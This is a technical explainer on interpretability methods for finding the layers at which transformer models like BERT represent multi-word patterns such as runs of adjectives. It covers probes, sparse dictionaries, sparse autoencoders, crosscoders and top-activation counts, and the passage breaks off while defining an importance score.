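# At which layers transformer language models begin to represent adjective sequences and other multi-word patterns

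## Background: layers, units and what it means for a layer to represent a pattern

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of words into a sequence of vectors, then revises those vectors in a fixed number of steps called layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Researchers can examine the vectors after any layer to see what information they contain. Some of this information concerns single words, such as the sense of "left" in a sentence, and some concerns several words together, such as a run of adjectives. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* that the model BERT reliably detects such runs only at about layer 8 of 12. Judging such a claim requires knowing how the vectors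 are computed, what counts as a pattern, and what it means for a layer to "represent" one.

### From words to hidden states

Suppose the input is "The critic called the show zany, lively, uninhibited." A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a general-purpose model of English (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. A rare word like "zany" may be split into two tokens, and each comma is a separate token, so the three adjectives and the commas between them take up at least five positions. For each position, the model looks up a learned vector for the token and adds another for the position. BERT also adds a vector that marks which of two input texts the token belongs to. The resulting vectors make up layer 0, and in the smaller of the two standard BERT models each has 768 numbers. At this layer, the vector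 for "lively" would be the same in a sentence about lively debate, provided the word stood in the same position.

Token vectors begin to reflect context in the layers above the embeddings. Each *layer* has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and the smaller BERT model has twelve layers. A token's *hidden state* at a given layer is the vector that the layer outputs for that token.

Attention brings in material from other positions. The model multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $i$ meets the key at every position $j$, and the result sets how much of the value at $j$ flows to $i$:

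$$a_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive, with a sum of one. If the weights at "lively" are 0.4 for "zany" and 0.4 for "uninhibited", most of what attention adds there is information about these two neighbours. Each layer of the smaller BERT runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

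The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. In the version of Vaswani and colleagues, it computes $\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$, with the same weights at every position. It receives information about neighbouring words only through attention. Attention can therefore carry to "lively" the information that the words on either side are adjectives, and the feed-forward part can then respond to the combination.

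A transformer could in principle detect a sequence of adjectives in a single layer, because attention can link any two positions in one step, and words like "zany" and "uninhibited" are adjectives in almost any context. If a trained model detects the sequence at layer 6 or 8, that is a result of training and not a requirement of the architecture, so the layer can only be found by measurement.

What each part computes does not replace the old vector. The model adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the *residual stream* and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate. For the most common current design, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the state after layer $\ell$ as the initial vector plus every update so far, which one can write for a single token as

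$$h^{(\ell)}=h^{(0)}+\sum_{m=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(m)}+f^{(m)}\right)$$

with $a^{(m)}$ for the attention update and $f^{(m)}$ for the feed-forward update in layer $m$. Information that layer 3 writes is thus still there at layer 10 unless some layer in between removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do exactly that. BERT departs a little from the formula. As *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) explains, BERT normalises the vector after each addition, so every step rescales the whole sum and not only the newest term. Old information persists in BERT too, but its size relative to the original vector is harder to track.

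The additive design makes it harder to identify the layer at which a pattern begins, because a pattern found at layer 8 may have been computed at layer 5 and carried forward.

### Encoders and decoders

In BERT, each position can attend to all the positions before and after it. In the GPT models, and in most of the models behind current chatbots, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions; the model sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Devlin and colleagues note that the literature often calls the two-sided type an *encoder* and the left-only type a *decoder*, because the latter can generate text. BERT learns to recover hidden tokens from the context on both sides, with 15 per cent of the tokens in each sequence chosen as targets, while a decoder learns to predict each token from those before it.

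The difference is large for a sequence still in progress. At "zany", a decoder has processed only "The critic called the show zany", which contains one adjective so far, and layer 80 has the same words to work with as layer 1. The decoder can register a pair of adjectives when it reaches "lively" and a run of three when it reaches "uninhibited". At the comma after "zany", it may well represent another adjective as likely, but it can't yet represent a sequence as having occurred. BERT can mark all three words as members of the run, including the first.

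A comparison of layers between encoders and decoders has to fix the word position as well as the layer. Averaging over all the adjectives in a run lowers the decoder's score because there is no run yet to detect at the first word. The low score can make it look as if the decoder starts to represent the run at a later layer, even though the drop has nothing to do with depth.

### Patterns between the word and the document

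A *mid-level pattern* is a regularity over several tokens, wider than a word sense and narrower than the structure of a document. Examples are a run of adjectives, a run of nouns, and a measurement with its conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". As an example of a word sense, Yun and colleagues give the verb "left", as in leaving a room, which the model has to distinguish from the left hand and the left wing of a party. Their wider examples span a whole passage, such as a stretch of text that repeats an earlier one, or the opening of a biography with its birth date, names, family and career.

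The boundary between mid-level and high-level patterns is not sharp. Yun and colleagues found that the two were active at similar layers, so they had to tell them apart by reading the examples. "Mid-level" is therefore best defined by how much text a pattern spans, without reference to layers. Otherwise, the claim that mid-level patterns appear in the middle layers would be true by definition.

"Several adjectives in a row" also covers two different constructions. In "a zany, lively show" the adjectives form a list. Each describes the show independently, they are separated by a comma, and they can be swapped or joined with "and". In "a big red ball" the adjectives are stacked. "Big" applies to the red ball, there is no comma, and "a red big ball" sounds wrong. A model could spot many lists from the commas and the conjunction with only a rough idea of what an adjective is, but stacked adjectives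 lack these cues. The examples that Yun and colleagues give for their adjective unit at layer 8 are lists, nearly all from reviews, so their result concerns lists and leaves open how the model represents stacked adjectives.

### Neurons, directions and units

A claim that part of a model responds to adjectives has to specify which part. The obvious candidate is the *neuron*, one of the numbers that the feed-forward part computes between its two matrices. The smaller BERT has 3,072 neurons in each layer. An activation function such as $\max(0,x)$ acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to study neurons individually. In principle, this reason doesn't apply to the 768 numbers of a hidden state. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the matrices that interact with it would give a model with identical behaviour. Their argument sets normalisation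 aside, but Yun and colleagues also found no clear meaning in single dimensions of BERT's hidden states.

The alternative is a *direction*, a fixed combination of all 768 numbers. In the simplest case, how strongly a direction is active in a hidden state depends on the dot product of the two vectors. A model's directions need not line up with its neurons, and a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) examine one explanation, that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when many were active at once, but kept more when features were rarely active, by letting their directions overlap.

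Features that share dimensions can interfere with each other. Suppose five features are represented by directions of length one, spaced evenly around a circle so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully active, a reading along a neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, even if that direction's feature is absent. A threshold just above 0.31 removes this false reading, as long as features seldom occur together. If two do, their false readings can add up and pass the threshold. A neuron whose direction lies between several feature directions will respond weakly to all of them. It is unclear whether large language models represent features this way to the same extent, and Elhage and colleagues are cautious about generalising from their toy models.

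Single neurons can also mislead because what they seem to represent can depend on the texts used to test them. Vijayakumar (2023), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who took the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT's final layer and asked people what the sentences had in common. On another collection of texts, the same neuron seemed to represent something else. The experimenters attributed this "interpretability illusion" to peculiarities of the collections, the way BERT places similar sentences close together, and annotator error. The same problem could affect any method that interprets a neuron or a direction from its strongest examples.

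This report uses *unit* to mean anything inside the model whose activation one tracks. A unit can be a neuron or a direction from a learned dictionary. A learned dictionary is a large set of directions chosen so that a few at a time can rebuild any hidden state.

### Three claims about a layer

Someone who says that layer 6 represents runs of adjectives may mean that a classifier can detect the pattern from that layer's hidden states, that a unit in that layer is active mainly when the pattern occurs, or that later layers use the information. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

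Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the concepts of representation in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science into three levels: an internal state may carry information, hold it in a usable form, or actually affect what the system does. The first level is a very weak requirement. The hidden states of layer 0 together determine the whole sentence, so by that standard layer 0 already represents every pattern in it. Researchers usually test for the second level by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as its input, and they treat its success as a sign that the information is in a usable form. To say that a unit represents a pattern is a narrower claim, because one direction must respond to the pattern and to little else, whereas a probe may combine hundreds of weak cues. Testing for the third level requires intervening in the model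 and observing how its behavior changes.

Researchers disagree about whether a system must use information in order to represent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's (2023) proposal that a pattern of activity represents something only if the system uses that information for a particular task. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes the notion much less general. We don't need to settle that dispute here and can just say which of the three claims we are making.

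In the adjective example, suppose that attention has brought some information about its neighbours to "lively" by layer 2 (the layer numbers here are invented). A probe can then already tell that the word belongs to a run by weighing up an adjective on the left, a comma on each side and "called" a few words back, though no unit has yet combined these cues. The direction that will later track runs is active at layer 4 for any word of praise, and its strongest examples don't consist mainly of runs until layer 6. If "uninhibited" is masked and BERT has to guess it, removing the direction from the hidden state of "lively" after layer 6, 7 or 8 makes an adjective less likely in the gap. Removing it after layer 9 has no effect, because a head in layer 9 has already copied the information across. Layers 2, 6 and 9 are therefore all correct answers to where the model represents the pattern, depending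 on whether "represents" means that a probe can read the pattern, that it has its own unit or that the model uses it.

Gaps of this sort occur in real models. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer decoder, converse with partners at four levels of expertise that the text never stated. A probe identified the level best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 (chance was 0.25). They then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between their activations to the residual stream at a chosen layer. On a scale where 1 means that the change carries through completely to the last layer, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. The scale relies on a probe at the last layer, where expertise is hardly readable. This would be a serious weakness on its own, but a check without a probe placed the transition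 at similar depths. Still, the results come from one model and 28 synthetic dialogues.

The probe may also fail to single out any layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes for a distinction between vision and language in the multimodal model Chameleon-7B were perfectly accurate at each of the 32 layers, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. A model can also use information at earlier layers than those where probes recover it well. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, exchanging the vectors at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but the exchange had no effect.

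The units a probe relies on are not necessarily the ones that affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements into features from a learned dictionary and found that intervening on the features closest to the probe's direction often had little effect on behaviour. Intervening on features chosen for both their closeness to that direction and how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often.

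If removing information from one place in a model doesn't change its performance, the model can do without that information there, but it may still use it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, yet removing the directions that held this information hardly affected performance. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. However, interventions on the queries and keys showed that the same directions had some influence on the link between partner brackets.

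The BERT result on adjectives concerns one unit, a direction. Yun and colleagues inspected the contexts in which this direction was most active and found runs of adjectives more consistently at layer 8 than at layer 4. A probe might detect the same runs at an earlier layer, and if any layers act on them, those could be anywhere above it.

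## Choosing a unit that can be followed from layer to layer

To measure where BERT begins to represent runs of adjectives, a researcher first has to choose a unit that can be identified at every layer being compared. If the unit changes between layer 4 and layer 8, a rise in the number of adjective runs may come from that change and not from anything the model does between the two layers.

Feed-forward neurons are the easiest units to obtain because the model already computes them, but each exists in only one layer. The smaller BERT has 36,864 of them, and neuron 500 of layer 4 has no special connection with neuron 500 of layer 5. One can follow each of the hidden state's 768 numbers through all the layers, but individually these numbers have no clear meaning. When Yun and colleagues plotted activation strength by layer for some of them, the curves showed no recognisable pattern. Their test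 didn't cover feed-forward neurons. A feed-forward neuron that responds to adjective runs may well exist, but its activations would provide information only about its own layer.

### One dictionary for all layers

Since earlier contributions persist in the hidden state, Yun and colleagues inferred that one set of directions might serve for all depths. They pooled the hidden states from all twelve layers of the smaller BERT into one set and modelled every vector $x$ in it as

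$$x=\Phi\alpha+\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha\ge 0$$

The matrix $\Phi$ has 768 rows, and its $m$ columns are the directions of the dictionary, which Yun and colleagues call *transformer factors*. The vector $\alpha$ holds one coefficient per factor, called the factor's activation. The remainder $\varepsilon$ should be small. No coefficient may be negative, so a factor is either absent or present to some degree, and most coefficients should be zero. This is called non-negative *sparse coding*. Yun and colleagues don't give the exact number of factors, but they say that $m$ is typically larger than 768.

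A small example with two dimensions and three factors shows how the coefficients come about. The factors are $\varphi_1=(1,0)$ for words of praise, $\varphi_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$ for members of an adjective run and $\varphi_3=(0,1)$ for words inside quotation marks, and the hidden state of "lively" is $x=(1.6,\,0.8)$. Each pair of factors can rebuild it exactly:

$$x=\varphi_1+\varphi_2,\qquad x=1.6\,\varphi_1+0.8\,\varphi_3,\qquad x\approx 2.67\,\varphi_2-1.33\,\varphi_3$$

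Coefficients cannot be negative, which excludes the solution with $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$. Of the other two, the solution with $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ describes the word as a word of praise in a run of adjectives, and the solution with $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_3$ describes it as a word of praise in quotation marks. Sparse coding selects the run of adjectives because its coefficients have the smaller sum, 2 compared with 2.4. The activation of $\varphi_3$ is therefore zero, even though its dot product with $x$ is 0.8. A factor's activation is more selective than a dot product because it also depends on whether other factors account for the same part of the vector.

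In general, the method finds the coefficients of a hidden state by solving

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x-\Phi\alpha\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_c\alpha_c$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the sum of the coefficients. Yun and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27. At that value, the best coefficients in the example are about 0.83 for $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ and zero for $\varphi_3$. The penalty shrinks the first two coefficients from 1 and leaves a remainder of about $(0.27,\,0.14)$, so $\varepsilon$ contains a little of the signal as well as noise.

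In practice $\Phi$ is unknown at the start, so the method alternates between two problems. With $\Phi$ fixed, it solves the problem above for a batch of 200 hidden states. With the coefficients fixed, it moves $\Phi$ one step towards the solution of

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \tfrac12\sum_i\frac{1}{f(x_i)}\lVert x_i-\Phi\alpha_i\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert\Phi_c\rVert\le 1$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the frequency of the token behind $x_i$. The weights prevent words like "the" from dominating the dictionary, since a common word appears in many batches but counts for little each time. (The paper prints the weights at a point in the formula where the matrix dimensions don't match. The version here follows their stated purpose, which is that all words in the vocabulary contribute equally.) The limit on the length of each factor is also necessary. Without it, longer factors with smaller coefficients would give the same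 reconstruction at almost no penalty. Yun and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, which took about two days on one consumer graphics card.

Layers can be compared because they share a dictionary, so a factor's activation is defined the same way at each layer. The adjective factor, number 35, is the same column of $\Phi$ at layer 4 as at layer 8, and the other columns are also the same. If the contexts that activate it most strongly change between layers, the hidden states must have changed. Yun and colleagues compare importance scores and pattern percentages across layers, and both measures rely on this shared definition.

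Some evidence also suggests that a single factor can carry precise information. Factor 30 responds to "left" as a verb. Using only its activation at layer 4, a simple classifier separated the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent for a BERT model with extra training in part-of-speech tagging. The classifier needed labelled examples only to set a cut-off for the activation. This result concerns a word sense, and factors for multi-word patterns may be less precise.

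### Does a pattern keep its direction?

Researchers who use a shared dictionary assume that a pattern has roughly the same direction at every depth. The architecture does not guarantee this, since a layer can read information along one direction and write it back along another. Suppose the direction for adjective runs turned by 60 degrees between layers 4 and 8. At layer 8, a hidden state that contained the pattern at full strength would then have only half the original dot product with the layer 4 direction. The factor would seem to weaken, or a second factor would replace it. A researcher who tracked only the second factor would conclude that the pattern begins later than it does.

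A feature's direction seems to change between layers in real models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a type of dictionary in which a feature can have a different direction at each layer. In their 18-layer model, most directions were far more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features lasted through the whole model while their directions changed quickly. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

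The closest modern relative of the BERT dictionary uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that replaces the optimisation for each vector with a single pass. An encoder computes the activations $z$ from a hidden state $h$, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets activations to zero if they are negative or, in some versions, too small. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature and corresponds to a column of $\Phi$. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the hidden states of all layers for each of several decoder models. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay active. Over ten million tokens, individual features were active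 at many layers. For any one token, though, a feature was often active at only one layer, which varied from token to token. The variance of a feature's active layer within one token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of its variance over all tokens.

Feature directions that change from layer to layer could explain this, so Lawson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learned transformation for each layer that brings its hidden states closer to those of the last layer. The results were similar, but the transformations were built to recover the model's predictions and may not align every feature. Competition between features could also explain it, because the SAE kept only the 32 largest activations for each hidden state. A feature could drop out because others had grown, even if the hidden state still contained its information.

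To show that information about an adjective run persists, one has to follow the same tokens through all the layers. Yun and colleagues found that a factor's strength in BERT changes smoothly from layer to layer and concluded that the model carries strong features upwards. But they took the strongest activations at each layer separately, so the tokens measured can differ between layers. The curve could therefore be smooth even if the factor were active at only one layer for each token.

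One can also check for drift without a dictionary by comparing adjectives that occur in runs with the same adjectives outside runs. At every layer, one averages the hidden states of each group and subtracts one average from the other. If the difference vectors at layers 4, 6 and 8 point in similar directions, a shared dictionary is a reasonable choice. The vectors will also reflect any other differences between the groups, such as commas, so the check works best on sentences that differ in little besides the run.

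### Matching separate dictionaries

Researchers more often train a separate SAE for each layer. Each SAE can then fit its own layer's directions, so researchers don't have to assume that a pattern keeps the same direction across layers. With ready-made collections such as Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, they also don't have to train their own. The drawback is that features are numbered arbitrarily. Feature 900 at layer 4 and feature 900 at layer 5 may be unrelated, so researchers have to work out which features correspond.

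One way is to compare decoder directions. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, take a feature with direction $f$ at one layer and match it to the feature at another layer whose direction $d_k$ is most similar:

$$j=\arg\max_k\ f\cdot d_k$$

All directions have length one, so the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The method needs no text. It works poorly between distant layers, so Laptev and colleagues matched consecutive layers and joined the matches into chains. If a direction turns by 20 degrees at every layer, its cosine between neighbouring layers is 0.94, but between layers 4 and 8 it is only 0.17. A chain can therefore follow a feature that a direct comparison would miss. But one wrong match makes the rest of the chain follow the wrong feature, and even a long series of good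 matches can end at a feature with a different meaning, so one still has to read the contexts for the features at both ends.

Another option is to match features by co-activation, meaning how closely their activations rise and fall together on the same text. This works no matter how much a feature's direction changes between layers, but it requires a lot of text and can pair features for different patterns that tend to occur together. The adjective runs that Yun and colleagues list come mostly from reviews, so a layer-8 feature for adjective runs might correlate best with a layer-4 feature for quotations from critics. That match would make the pattern seem to begin earlier than it does.

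Laptev and colleagues tested whether features with similar decoder directions also activate together in Gemma 2 2B. They grouped features by whether their best match in the preceding layer, or in the attention or feed-forward output of their own layer, was active on the same token. Similarity scores differed clearly between the groups, which supports using decoder similarity as a rough guide to joint activity. Because this is a tendency across many features, a single match can still be wrong, so it makes sense to require both a similar direction and similar activations for a claim about one adjective feature.

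Even a perfect matching method can only find features that both dictionaries contain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer and data, changing only the random seed that determines the starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features in the small decoder-only model Pythia-160M and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries were larger. Many of the features that were not shared had clear interpretations, so a pattern missing from one dictionary may turn up in the next.

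This matters for claims about onset. If the SAE at layer 6 has a feature for adjective runs and the SAE at layer 4 has none, the model may have formed the pattern between those layers, or the training run at layer 4 may have missed it. Two SAEs trained on the same layer can differ in more than half of their features, so a low match rate between neighbouring layers is weak evidence of a change in the model. The remedy is to train several SAEs at each layer and count how many of them have the feature.

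A shared seed can lead to the opposite error. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all its SAEs started from the same seed. They suspect this helps explain why Balagansky and colleagues had earlier found such good matches between adjacent layers. Dictionaries can end up with similar directions partly because they started from identical ones. The matches may still be useful for following a feature, but the match rate would overstate how much the layers have in common. Laptev and colleagues also used Gemma Scope for their main experiments. Their check on joint activity makes purely accidental matches less likely, but it doesn't remove the effect of the seed.

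The effect of the seed depends on how training enforces sparsity. In the two-dimensional example above, the penalty on the sum of the coefficients favoured one of two exact solutions. Many current SAEs use TopK, which instead limits the number of active features and ignores their size. With a limit of two, TopK would favour neither $\varphi_1+\varphi_2$ nor $1.6\,\varphi_1+0.8\,\varphi_3$, since each uses two features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced a severe form of this ambiguity to a few extremely large values in the hidden states. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction, which each training run reconstructed from a different set of features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second run, compared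 with about 27 of 50 random features. Adding a penalty on the size of the activations raised the share of the top 50 features with a counterpart from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent.

Yun and colleagues' dictionary has such a penalty, so this problem should affect it less, although Delisle and Tan tested only SAEs in decoders. Their results also suggest choosing an adjective feature by the contexts in which it is active, because the features that matter most under ablation can be the least reproducible. A dictionary with a good reconstruction score can still miss the patterns of interest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. When they removed that direction before training, the most important features became much more reproducible, but the shared portion of the whole dictionary stayed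 between 44 and 68 per cent.

### Dictionaries trained jointly across layers

A *crosscoder* avoids matching by learning one set of features for all layers while giving each feature its own direction at each layer. In the version of Lindsey and colleagues, a feature's activation depends on the hidden states $h^{(\ell)}$ of a token at all layers at once, and a separate decoder rebuilds each layer:

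$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell}W^{(\ell)}_{\mathrm{enc}}h^{(\ell)}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat h^{(\ell)}=W^{(\ell)}_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b^{(\ell)}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

As Lindsey and colleagues explain, Yun and colleagues treat a feature as the same across layers if it has the same direction, whereas a crosscoder treats it as the same if it is active on the same data. The length of a feature's decoder vector at each layer shows how strongly the feature contributes there. Most features in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder peaked at one layer and faded gradually on either side. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a lower loss than 18 separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because it didn't have to store the same feature many times. However, it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss.

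Decoder lengths can mislead about the layer at which a pattern begins. The activation $z$ may come entirely from layer 8, where the run of adjectives is easy to detect, while the layer 4 decoder uses $z$ to predict the hidden state at layer 4. If words in runs tend to be words of praise next to commas, that decoder can have a substantial length even though no unit at layer 4 distinguishes a run from a single word of praise.

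Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the gap between what a feature writes and what it reads. They trained crosscoders on eight positions in the middle layers of four decoders. For each feature, they blanked out the input from one layer at a time and recorded the relative change $S^{(\ell)}$ in its activation. They then computed

$$c=\frac{\sum_\ell S^{(\ell)}}{\max_\ell S^{(\ell)}}$$

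which is 1 if the feature depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. In Pythia-410M, the average was about 2. The same ratio for decoder lengths was above 7. Features that seemed to span nearly all the layers thus took their information from about two.

The crosscoders also did worse than separate SAEs on three of the four models when Demou and colleagues used the features to classify texts by properties such as topic, language and sentiment. Their F1 scores were 13 to 18 points lower on those three models and slightly higher on GPT-2 Small. A modified version, which links a feature's weights across layers and randomly hides some layers during training, beat the separate SAEs on all four models and roughly doubled the average dependence ratio. But hiding layers favors features that draw on several of them, so the span of such a feature partly reflects the training method.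 Each result comes from a single training run.

None of the classification tasks involved a grammatical pattern. Demou and colleagues also had a language model sort the features into semantic concepts and surface patterns, and they counted grammatical roles as surface patterns. A feature for adjective runs might well have been classed as a surface pattern too, so the finding that standard crosscoders learn mostly surface patterns is no reason to expect them to miss runs of adjectives.

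Research on crosscoders in 2025 mostly compared models or stages of training. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one of two models tended to be active often and on unrelated things. Features confined to a few layers could have the same weakness, but this would have to be tested separately. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to follow linguistic features through training, and trained each crosscoder with three seeds. It averages its summary statistics over the seeds, which reduces the effect of an unlucky run but doesn't show whether a particular feature recurs across seeds.

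Restricting which layers a crosscoder can read makes it clearer where a feature starts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a crosscoder causal if it reads only from the current layer and earlier ones, and acausal if it can read from any layer. Lindsey and colleagues tried a causal design in which each feature reads from one layer and helps to rebuild that layer and all later ones. Such a crosscoder would detect a feature for adjective runs at one definite layer. But training assigns that layer to improve the overall reconstruction, so it may not be the earliest layer at which the feature could be detected. The design also needed three to four times as many features to perform as well as the unrestricted one.

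Crosscoders have a further limitation for counting adjective runs layer by layer, since each feature has only one activation per token for the whole model. Lawson and colleagues gave up a similar design because they could no longer plot how a feature's activation changes with depth. One could rank contexts by the term that a single layer adds to the sum inside the ReLU, but training never requires that term to detect the pattern on its own. A dictionary shared by all layers is the most direct choice for such a count, as it gives each feature a separate activation at each layer. SAEs trained on single layers, with several seeds each, can then show whether a feature really starts late or only appears to because its direction changes between layers.

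## Counting the pattern among a unit's strongest activations

With a dictionary shared across layers, a researcher can collect the contexts in which a factor is strongest at layer 4 and at layer 8, then count how many in each set contain a run of adjectives. A unit's *top-activation share* for a pattern is the percentage of its strongest contexts at a given layer that contain the pattern. Yun and colleagues published such percentages for ten patterns in BERT, but not for runs of adjectives.

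### From a corpus to a curve

The researcher first runs the model over a large collection of text and records the unit's activation on every token at each layer of interest. The text has to contain enough instances of the pattern. If only 80 of its tokens lie in adjective runs, they can make up at most 40 per cent of the 200 strongest activations, however well the unit detects the pattern.

Yun and colleagues don't name the corpus behind their rankings, though the excerpts read like Wikipedia articles. The blogger credwood, who adapted their code for other models, reports in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that the "sentences" they gave BERT are stretches of text cut to length. Many start or stop mid-sentence, so some runs of adjectives may be incomplete. credwood adds that Yun and colleagues collected hidden states at every other layer, although their formulas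 cover all twelve. The contexts and percentages they published do all come from even-numbered layers.

The researcher then sorts the tokens by activation at each layer and keeps the strongest $K$, each with some surrounding text. Yun and colleagues set $K$ to 200 when calculating their percentages.

The researcher needs a written rule for what counts as the pattern before anyone reads these contexts. For adjective runs, the rule might require the ranked token to be in a run of at least two adjectives that describe the same thing, with only commas, conjunctions or adverbs between them. Yun and colleagues display "a dark and delicious delight" and "an engaging humour" among the contexts for their adjective factor. The first satisfies this rule, but the second doesn't because it has only one adjective. A rule requiring three adjectives would exclude both. The condition on the ranked token matters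 because a passage from a review often contains a run somewhere, even if the unit responded to a different word.

A small change in the rule for what counts as a match can change the share considerably. For factor 13, which responds to measurements with a conversion in brackets, the appendix lists fifteen contexts at layer 10. Eleven convert physical units, such as knots to kilometres per hour. Three have a second sum of money in brackets, and one has a woman's maiden name. The share is 73 per cent if only physical units count and 93 per cent if money counts too. Yun and colleagues don't give the rule they used for any of their patterns.

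A label can also be accurate but too broad. Factor 99 is labelled "past tense", and all fifteen contexts listed for it contain a past-tense verb, but so does much of the text in any encyclopedia. In nearly all of the fifteen, a magazine, critic or company ranks, describes or releases a song, game or book, which is a far narrower pattern. A share of 100 per cent for "past tense" would therefore be weak evidence about the factor. Researchers can check for this problem by labelling a few hundred random contexts from the same corpus and comparing the shares. If a pattern appears in 60 per cent of a unit's strongest activations, that is strong evidence when it appears in only 2 per cent of random contexts, but no evidence when it appears in 60 per cent of them.

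Labellers who know which layer a context comes from may give the later layers the benefit of the doubt. It is better to shuffle the contexts from all layers together with the random ones, hide their origin, and have two people label them independently. Raw agreement between the two can be misleading when one answer is very common. Suppose they agree on 95 per cent of the contexts, and each of them marks 90 per cent as runs. By chance alone they would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82$ per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible:

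$$\kappa=\frac{0.95-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.72$$

The wording of the rule can also favour one layer. The example contexts that Yun and colleagues print beside their percentages come from layer 8. If they also chose the pattern names by looking at layer 8, the names would fit that layer best, and the shares at other layers would be too low. A researcher can reduce this bias by writing the rule from contexts at several layers in one half of the corpus, then counting matches in the other half.

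With the labels in hand, the share at layer $\ell$ is

$$s^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}y_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $y_i^{(\ell)}$ is 1 if the $i$-th strongest context at that layer shows the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. Plotted against the layer number, the shares give a curve for the pattern.

Even if 100 per cent of a unit's strongest activations fall on the pattern, the unit may miss most instances of it. In a corpus with 5,000 adjective runs, a unit could be inactive on 4,800 of them and still have only adjective runs among its top 200 activations. Measuring how many it misses requires text in which annotators have marked every instance. Yun and colleagues had such text only for the verb "left", where their single-factor classifier found 95.8 per cent of the verbs. They report no comparable figure for any multi-word pattern.

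### The importance score

Reading hundreds of contexts for each factor and layer is slow, and Yun and colleagues also used a measure that needs no reading. The *importance score* of factor $c$ at layer $\ell$ is the mean of its 1,000 largest activations there:

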